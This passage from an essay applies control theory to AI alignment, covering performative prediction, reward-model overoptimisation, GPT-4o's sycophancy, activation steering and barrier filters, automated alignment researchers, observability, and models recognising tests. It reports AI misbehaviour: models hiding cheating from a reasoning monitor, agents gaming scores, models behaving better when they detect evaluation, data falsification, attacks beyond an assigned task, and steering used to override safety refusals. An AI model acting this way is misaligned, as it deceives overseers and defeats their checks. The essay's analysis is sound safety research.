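One reply to Lucas is to estimate whatever stays the same when policy changes. In the inflation example, this means estimating how output responds to surprises and working out expectations separately for each policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* does this with existing models of the American economy. This kind of analysis has to explain people's behaviour, because past correlations don't show which parts of that behaviour will stay fixed. A further difficulty is that people may also expect the policy itself to change.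 Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work showing that the method recommended by Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is open to the Lucas critique too.

Another reply is to make the controller predictable. Lucas thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people would respond to a rule they understood, but no hope of forecasting how they would respond to improvised decisions. He concluded that a government must tell its citizens what rule it will follow if it wants to predict their response. Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules that legislators could change only after a two-year delay. A government following such a rule can still respond to measurements, since only the formula is fixed in advance.

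Lars Peter Hansen and Sargent brought robust control into economics, most fully in their book *Robustness* (2008). Their policymaker has a model but doesn't fully trust it, so she imagines an opponent who can distort it and chooses the policy that does best against the worst distortion. To decide how much distortion to allow, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily the available data would reveal it. Suppose the random influences on output have a standard deviation of 1 point. With a hundred observations, a statistician judging whether their average is 0 or 0.2 would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, so a cautious policymaker should allow for a shift of 0.2.

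This protects the policymaker against errors that past data couldn't rule out, but the change Lucas described may be much larger. When people came to expect 6 per cent inflation instead of 2, the line in the earlier example shifted by 2 points, ten times what she had allowed for. She could not have predicted this from data collected under the old policy, because the line shifted only after the policy changed.

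### Predictions that change their own data

Machine learning has a similar problem when a model's predictions influence what it predicts. If a website predicts that you will like a video and displays it prominently, you are more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers will fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of work on such predictions, traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this influence made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 three economists replied that some forecast would still come true after publication, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range and vary continuously with the forecast, though this doesn't tell a forecaster how to find it.

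The obvious method is to retrain the model whenever the data change. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in the original paper *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. Their condition depends on three numbers:

- ε limits how strongly the data react. If the model's settings change by one unit, turning the old data into the new requires moving the data points by at most ε on average.
- β limits how sensitive training is to data. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss, which is the penalty for errors, changes by at most β.
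- γ measures the curvature of the loss. If the settings change by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at least γ.

If two models are a distance x apart, the data they produce differ by at most εx, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεx. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit change in the settings, the best settings for the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)x apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single point, where retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call that point **performatively stable**.

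The simplest case is a model that publishes one number, p, as its prediction, when the average outcome is then

1 + ep.

If training minimises the squared error, β and γ are equal and the theorem requires e to be less than 1. With e = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, settling at 2. A published prediction of 2 produces an average outcome of 2. With e = 1.2, retraining gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the predictions grow without limit.

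The theorem limits how strongly the data react on average, so some may react more strongly than others. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) works out how much more strongly some of the data can react, with retraining still settling, if the rest don't react at all. If a quarter of the outcomes in the example always average 1 and the rest still have e = 1.2, the overall average is 1 + 0.9p, and retraining settles at 10.

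*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a more general result for methods that update a model as data arrive. The result requires only that the method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a model picked at random from all those deployed so far then becomes approximately stable, however the data change in response to the models.

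A stable prediction can still be a bad one, though. Take e = 1.2 again, but allow only predictions from 0 to 10. Retraining reaches 10 in the seventh round and stays there. The average outcome is now 13, and no permitted prediction is closer, so 10 is performatively stable. It is also the worst prediction in the range, with an error of 3. A prediction of 0 would have produced an average outcome of 1, and so an error of only 1. But nobody could learn this from the data collected at 10, where a prediction of 0 would appear to be off by 13.

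Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change the model. They also point out that a model can reduce its error either by learning to fit the present data or by steering people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. If overseers kept revising a test for an AI, and the AI kept changing in response, the test and the AI's behaviour might eventually match, but this alone would not show that the AI was safe.

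### Selected for a score

People can't rate every answer a language model gives during training, so developers often train it to score well on a **reward model**, a second network that learns to predict people's ratings. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the large model's scores rose for a while and then fell.

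They tested a very simple kind of optimisation, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The large model's score, measured relative to where it started, fitted the formula

d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants and d measures how far the picking has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. The score is highest at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone.

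The language model doesn't change in this procedure, so it can't be anticipating anything. The problem comes from choosing the answer with the highest score, because each score is the sum of quality and error, and the choice favours both. If quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 4 points above average will have quality only 2 points above average, on average, which is still an improvement. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores will consist almost entirely of error, and the chosen answers may be no better than average.

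Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty may not help when extreme errors are common enough. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, can also make a model worse if developers optimize too strongly.

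OpenAI researchers reported a related problem in the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning was good at detecting when the model cheated on its tasks. The researchers then trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning often no longer revealed it. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone, because training rewarded any change that prevented the monitor from flagging its reasoning, including hiding the evidence. The researchers recommended against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, so that monitors could continue to rely on it.

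### Which guarantees survive

These examples involve different kinds of plant, and control theory's guarantees don't fail in the same way for all of them.

If a plant only reacts to its controller, most of the theory still applies, because the reaction is one more feedback loop. In the prediction example, the loop returns e times the prediction, and the small-gain theorem gives the same condition, e < 1, and the same limit, 1/(1 − e). Robust stability therefore still holds if the uncertainty set includes the reaction, but someone must check that a limit measured under the old controller also holds under the new one. The reaction causes more problems for adaptive control, because every change the controller makes can alter the plant it is learning about.

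The theory of performative prediction describes such reactions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory assumes data respond smoothly to the model and does not represent people's goals. The public in Lucas's account looks further ahead, but ordinary households aren't trying to defeat the central bank. An economist can still analyse a fixed rule together with the expectations it creates.

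A plant selected for scoring well causes a different problem. The loop may be stable, with the score staying where the controller wants it, while the quality the score is meant to measure gets worse. Guarantees based on average errors, such as those for an LQG controller, which assumes Gaussian noise, no longer apply, because selection favors answers with unusual errors. A worst-case limit on the error still helps. If the score of every possible answer is within b of its true quality, the answer with the highest score is at most 2b worse than the best one, because its own score can be too high by b and the best answer's score can be too low by b. But a test on ordinary answers can't establish such a limit for the unusual answers that selection finds.

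A plant that plans around its controller is even harder to control. Suppose the house with the thermostat has a tenant who would like it warmer than 20 °C. If he runs a 500-watt heater, the thermostat cuts back its own and the room warms by only a quarter of a degree. An engineer who had allowed for 500 watts of unwanted heat from any source could have guaranteed that limit, whatever the tenant intended. So the tenant puts ice on the thermometer instead. If this makes it read 4 degrees too low, the thermostat turns up its own heater and the room warms by 3.6 degrees.

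Worst-case design protects against an adversary only within the bounds the engineer assumed. Here she would also have needed a bound on what the tenant could do to the thermometer. She can't safely find that bound by watching him for a week, because he might leave the thermometer alone until she goes. A capable AI might likewise behave well during a test if it could recognise one.

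## What has feedback control achieved on AI systems so far?

The feedback loops people have built around AI models have mostly controlled easier systems than the tenant with the ice. Chatbot companies release a model, collect user ratings and test results, and train the next version to correct what went wrong. Researchers have also put controllers inside language models, and some have let AI agents run the retraining loop.

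### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like those that scored well more likely. Before a release, the company tests the new version on fixed sets of questions, asks expert staff to talk to it, and gives it to a small group of users to see whether they like it.

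OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this loop failed in April 2025, when an update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

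The weight given to users' ratings can change which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 7 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but adding users' points with a weight of 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead, 9.7 to 9.5.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The new version did well on fixed question sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of trial users liked it. Such a trial relies partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault.

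OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then watched how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

So user feedback helped both to cause the fault and to reveal it. The recovery is a good example in favour of the feedback reply, since OpenAI restored the old model before it had fully worked out what had gone wrong with the new one. But OpenAI had a good version to go back to, and ordinary users could notice the fault within days. Afterwards the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let its staff's judgement block a release even when the metrics looked good.

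### Steering a model from the inside

Retraining is expensive and can damage a model's other abilities, so researchers have looked for ways to correct a model while it is running. The most obvious way is to change its prompt. In 2023 Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated a language model as a plant and its prompt as the control input, and asked which outputs a suitable prompt could produce. This is a question about controllability, meaning whether some input can move a plant from its current state to the state the controller wants.

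Other researchers act on the model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which receives long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes new ones to the next layer. Activation steering changes these numbers as the model processes the text. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as successive moments in time. They run the model on examples of the behaviour they want and the behaviour they don't want. The error at layer k, written r(k), is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

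Nguyen and colleagues show that several popular steering methods are proportional controllers, because they add a correction proportional to the error r(k). Like the simple thermostat, such methods can leave a permanent error. If each layer passes on the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, correcting half the error at each layer makes it settle at 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a full PID controller, which also adds up the errors from earlier layers and responds to the change in error from one layer to the next.

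They tested the method on two small models with 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. A classifier trained for the purpose and a language model acting as a judge each measured how much of the output was toxic.

| Model and instrument | No steering | Best proportional method | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B, language model | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
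| Llama3-8B, classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B, language model | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

Steering clearly reduced toxicity but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by one or two points. The advantage of PID over the best proportional method is less certain, since the ranges of results from ten runs overlap in every row. PID steering cut toxicity by a factor of about eight on both models when measured by the classifier, but by a factor of 4.6 on Gemma and 3.4 on Llama when measured by the language model.

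Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if the gains are small enough, and that the integral term removes any lasting error that steering can reach. However, the proof is about the average error over many prompts. If one prompt's activations are too high by 1 and another's are too low by 1, the average error is zero even though both are wrong. The method also calculates its corrections beforehand from training examples. In the toxicity test, it adds the same corrections for every prompt and doesn't measure how a particular reply is going, so for the person using the model it is closer to open-loop control.

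Steering works just as well for harmful purposes, and anyone with access to a model's activations can use it. Nguyen and colleagues also used their controller to make models comply with harmful requests that safety training had taught them to refuse. It succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on Llama3.1-8B and 93 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B.

### Barriers around text

A filter could intervene only when a reply is about to become harmful. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes an early filter of this kind, which removes candidates for the next word that would break a limit on toxicity. As with other safety filters, the hard part is finding a suitable barrier function.

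*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to supply a barrier function. The training data are the model's activations at every word of replies that people or automated classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. The network learns to give positive values to activations from safe replies and negative values to those from unsafe ones. While the model is writing, the filter tracks how the activations are changing. If the barrier's value is negative, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, much as the filter near the wall adjusted the vehicle's speed.

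Tran and colleagues tested the filter on four families of models against ten kinds of attack, and report that the attacks succeeded much less often. The filter calculates its correction from a formula, which made it 58 to 79 times as fast as the closest rival method. Users can also combine barriers, such as one against violence and one against leaks of private information, without retraining either.

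The guarantee holds only if the learned barrier is right. An engineer can check a vehicle's distance from a wall with a tape measure, but there is no such check on a network's prediction of whether a set of activations will lead to harm. The training data are also rough, because every word of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening sentence. The guarantee also rests on the assumptions that the filter can move the activations anywhere and that they change smoothly from one word to the next.

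Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, offer a more detailed proof for a much simpler model. Let h be the amount by which a toxicity score is below its limit. An ordinary barrier filter keeps h from becoming negative but allows it to get very close to zero. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε, so they give the controller a penalty

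V = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls toward ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 when h is 0.3 and 4.6 when h is 0.101. The controller must keep reducing this penalty whenever h is below a chosen target. If it does, h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The controller adjusted the first token, and the toxicity score depended on the second. The limit on toxicity was 0.5, the margin 0.1 and the target 0.3. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the older filter. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3 per cent violated the margin that the theorem is supposed to guarantee. The theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, while the simulated one acted at intervals. The researchers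 think this may explain the failures but haven't confirmed it.

Their theorem also holds when the measurement is imperfect, as long as the error has a limit. If the score the filter uses is always within 0.04 of the true score, a margin of 0.1 guarantees a true margin of 0.06. But someone would have to establish that limit for every state the model could be in. The theorem also assumes that the controller can intervene as strongly as it needs to, and it leaves out features of real language models, such as the random choice of the next word. Singh and colleagues leave even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to future work.

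### Automated researchers

In a study from August 2026, AI agents ran the whole loop of proposing, training and measuring. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, invented facts, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. (Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.)

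Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could see what the other agents had tried and build on what worked.

The score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction the method had closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although the ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

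The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, so some faults were still far from fixed.

A feedback loop can easily raise a score without fixing the fault that the score is meant to measure, as happened with the over-optimised reward models described earlier. To check for this, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark. They repeated the training on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. They also used Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation. They also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

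When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to the hidden benchmark. This suggests that the number and variety of measurements contributed a lot to the success.

A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or copied the format of a test. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but they caution that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

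They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 85 per cent for the agents' best methods. This difference is weaker evidence about skill than it seems. The researchers worked in open loop, since each had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents worked in closed loop, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

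The agents didn't need an explanation of how a model comes to deceive or flatter. They did benefit from what people already knew. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the work on sycophancy, the part of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. (They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.)

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model correcting a stronger one is close to what supporters of the feedback reply hope for, but these two were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The Petri score was also what Sonnet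 was trying to raise, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks, though Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

The version of the study on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a broader title, which omits the other title's qualifier "well-characterized". The qualifier matters because somebody had already identified each of the ten faults and built several tests for it.

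### Proof or practice

Neither OpenAI's loop nor the automated researchers' loop has a proof of stability. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, considers this a serious gap. He complains that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which other researchers can't easily generalise or compare, and he wants formal control theory to be central to the field. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to laws and institutions, and asks researchers to specify what they can measure and change at each layer. This could reveal conflicts between safety measures, such as badly chosen training data that undermine an output filter.

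The main objection is that formal methods can't handle anything as complicated as a large AI model. Perrier replies that control theory has tools for random and uncertain systems, which can show that a system is very likely to stay safe even if they can't show that it always will.

His own example shows how much is still missing. It treats a safety score y as a weighted sum of the model's internal settings w, plus noise:

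y = c·w + noise,

where the engineer knows c. Anyone who knew c would know how much to change each setting to get a given change in the score. In a real model the relationship is far from linear, so a c that was accurate before training might be wrong after it. Perrier presents this only as a toy model. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, also want to learn from control engineering, but they doubt that its methods can transfer directly. Those methods mostly start from explicit equations, which modern AI systems don't have, so they argue that researchers must first redefine ideas such as stability and robustness.

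In *At least it's an ethos?*, a post about a lecture in his graduate course on feedback, Recht (2026) is sceptical of both AI and control theory. He writes that people in AI build first, fix the bugs later and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, while control theorists want the mathematics before anyone builds anything. Recht thinks optimal control is a helpful way to organise a design with many settings, but he calls it "a local framework". Realistic problems are too hard to solve exactly, and Doyle's counterexample shows that even an exact solution can be fragile. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

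The record so far fits Recht's view better than Perrier's. The feedback loops that have corrected faults in working models did so by trial and error, while the most complete proof covers only an idealised model that acts continuously and lacks important features of real language models. But Recht's view offers little reassurance to anyone who accepts the one-try premise. A pilot programme is useful if it resembles the system it is meant to prepare for and if people can recover from its failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares say neither condition holds for superintelligence.

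### Faults that people can recognise

The successes all depended on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and none of the models was too advanced for its overseers to judge. ChatGPT's users could recognise flattery, and people can tell whether a paragraph is toxic. The automated researchers had benchmarks that people had already checked.

Chen and colleagues expect this to get harder. An agent can't reduce a fault that has no benchmark, and a fault that was too rare or minor to measure in one model could be dangerous in the next. Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each measurement would then take days instead of minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They suggest training a forecaster to predict a new model's faults from its training and from the faults of earlier models. Overseers would then need a model of the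 plant after all, although they might learn it from data and be unable to explain it.

They also didn't test whether their corrections last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. In recursive self-improvement, a correction might have to survive many rounds of further training, or overseers would have to find and correct the fault again after each round.

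## Can overseers measure what they need to correct?

The automated researchers could reduce only the faults that somebody had built a test for. Control engineers have an exact version of this limit. A plant is **observable** if an engineer can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over time. If she can't work out part of the state, a fault there may grow without any sign.

### A calm reading

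Suppose the state is a list of n numbers, x, and a sensor produces one number, y, at each step. With no input,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ,

where the matrix A describes how the state changes and the row C describes what the sensor picks up. Starting from x₀, the sensor reads Cx₀, then CAx₀, then CA²x₀ and so on. Rudolf Kalman's condition for observability is that the matrix with the rows

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

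has rank n, which means that no row is a combination of the others. In words, the first n readings must provide n independent facts about the state. Later readings add nothing new. If there is an input, the engineer knows what it was and can subtract its effect.

A plant can pass this test even if the sensor measures only one of its variables. A train's position sensor doesn't measure speed, but two readings a second apart reveal it. Now take a plant with two numbers, a and b, and a sensor that measures only a:

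aₜ₊₁ = 0.5aₜ + uₜ

bₜ₊₁ = 2bₜ + uₜ

Here C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 0), which is half of C, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. If a starts at 1, b starts at 0.001 and the controller does nothing, after 20 steps a has fallen to about a millionth and b has passed 1,000.

A better controller can't help, even if it learns or has unlimited computing power. Suppose two copies of the plant have the same a, but b starts at 0.001 in one and −0.001 in the other. Both produce the same readings, so any controller has to give them the same inputs. Those inputs cancel when we subtract one b from the other, so the gap between them doubles at every step. After 20 steps the gap is more than 2,000, so b is more than 1,000 from zero in at least one copy. The input acts on b strongly enough to correct it, but the controller has no way of finding out which way to push.

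An engineer doesn't have to observe everything. If b halved at each step instead of doubling, she could ignore it, as long as she knew it was shrinking.

Passing Kalman's test isn't enough either. Suppose that a hundredth of b leaks into a at each step. The rank is now 2, and the engineer can calculate b by taking the reading of a, subtracting what a would have been without the leak, and multiplying the difference by 100. But if each reading could be wrong by 0.1, the calculated b could be wrong by 15. She also can't do the calculation without knowing how large the leak is.

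### Reading every number

An AI model seems to pass the test of observability easily, since developers can read every weight and activation, as if each variable had its own sensor. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, Millidge calls observability "theoretically almost total", but adds that making sense of the numbers will take advances in interpretability.

Overseers want to know, for instance, whether a model would switch off its monitoring if it had a real chance to. The model's weights determine the answer, and running the model in that situation would reveal it. But nobody knows how to calculate the answer from the weights, and developers can't run the model in every situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens. The engineer in the example could calculate b because she knew how b affected a, but developers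 don't know how a willingness to deceive would show up in the model's activations.

So most training instead uses people's judgement of what the model did as its sensor. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the AI because they thought the hand was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball.

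Lang and Forré describe such mistakes with mathematics much like Kalman's. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of computer code and cares about four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. One piece has a security flaw that she misses. Her beliefs about the code form a table with a row for each piece and a column for each feature. The column for security flaws contains only zeros, so the table has rank 3. Her scores are therefore consistent with any attitude to security flaws, and a developer who infers her values from them could end up with an AI that prefers code with security flaws.

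Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes. Suppose she gives working code 2 points and deducts 5 for a security flaw. If she misses a flaw in a working piece of code, she gives it 2 points, although by her own standards it deserves −3. If she notices the flaw in a similar piece, she gives that piece −3. Someone who knows which flaw she noticed can work out that she deducts 5 for a flaw, and can then correct the first score. This is encouraging because the evaluator doesn't have to find every flaw. But someone else has to know what she believed and which features she cares about, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list of those features.

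### Problems that iteration hides

Corrections can also make a sensor worse. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines an executive who pays software developers to reduce error messages on his dashboard. They can earn the money by fixing errors or by writing programs that fail without sending a message. In the second case, customers have as many problems as before, but the executive sees fewer of them. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because it favours whatever mistakes people overlook. Neither the developers nor the AI has to intend this.

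Some problems don't appear in tests. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use. Or someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator and get one that works perfectly, without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth also quotes Christiano's distinction between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error is enough for the first task because we can see how Bob votes, but for the second we would need to understand what makes a decision good.

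Readers objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. They argued that training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it could bring developers closer to success even if too much of it does harm. Wentworth answered that companies will fix easily noticed problems anyway, because customers complain, and that further research on such methods would matter only in a narrow range of cases. He thinks relying on iteration to align human-level AI will almost certainly fail. One critic pointed out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth was using, considers the effect far less important than Wentworth does.

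The experiments described earlier partly support both sides. OpenAI's training against a monitor often hid a model's cheating without stopping it, as Wentworth would predict. But the automated researchers' corrections carried over to hidden benchmarks, so training can reduce a fault without merely hiding it. Researchers could tell these outcomes apart only because they had kept some measurement out of the training. That seems to me the practical lesson of the dispute, but it is hard to apply because every measurement that developers use for correction becomes less useful for checking the result.

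### Distance from an unknown goal

A thermostat needs a target temperature, such as 20°C, as well as a thermometer. Overseers of AI have no such precise target because people don't fully know what they want. Overseers therefore can't always correct an AI well. They also have to protect the process by which people learn what they want, which a persuasive AI could distort.

An optimistic reply is that if a question about values is too hard for anyone to answer, people have probably already settled the simpler ones, such as whether to avoid extinction, and AI tools could help with the rest. This works if the dangerous choices look like simple questions, but the fusion generator didn't, because nobody thought to ask about bombs.

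A reader of Millidge's essay objected that people have only a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to detect how close a model is to it. With a reliable measure, the reader argued, developers could just adjust the weights to reduce the distance and would not need control theory. That argument goes too far, because repeatedly adjusting something to reduce a measured error is feedback, and a model that kept learning would need more than one adjustment. The reader's first point is harder to answer. Overseers could aim for a safe set instead of a set point, because "does not disable its monitoring" is easier to define than "has good values", but they would still need to detect when a model was close to the edge of that set.

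### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in about 1 test in 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low.

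In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability known as **evaluation awareness**. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. For each model, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. A model that guessed would get 50 per cent. The results ranged from 76 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best.

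These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted, and they depend on the models answering honestly. The choice of transcripts also affects the results. Every model that Li and colleagues compared on this point was more likely to take a transcript for real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. Overall, which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

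Testers can also check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it is aware of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a check by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra was OpenAI's most capable widely released model when it came out in September 2026. At the maximum reasoning setting, it expressed this awareness in 50.6 per cent of samples. At the setting Apollo used to compare models, the rate was 41.1 per cent, against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5.

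The rate doesn't rise with every release. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found awareness in 16 per cent of samples from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent in a version of GPT-5.5. But according to OpenAI's card, Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so these figures may not be comparable with the later ones.

Awareness makes good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days.

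Bad results also become ambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might not have attacked real systems. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

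OpenAI has some evidence that awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's better behaviour. It used simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra also expressed awareness in its reasoning more often, in 9.6 per cent of cases compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison can't rule out awareness that a model didn't express.

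Even a model's written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog found that, after training aimed at capability, one model came to reason so elaborately about how it would be graded that they sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. They add that a model may recognise such a test and still guess wrongly which behaviour will earn the reward.

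### Reasoning that overseers can read

The chain of thought has been one of the overseers' best sensors, since it can show why a model did something. This matters most when the action alone is ambiguous. A model that fails a test on purpose may give the same answers as one that can't do better, just as the two copies of the plant gave the same readings.

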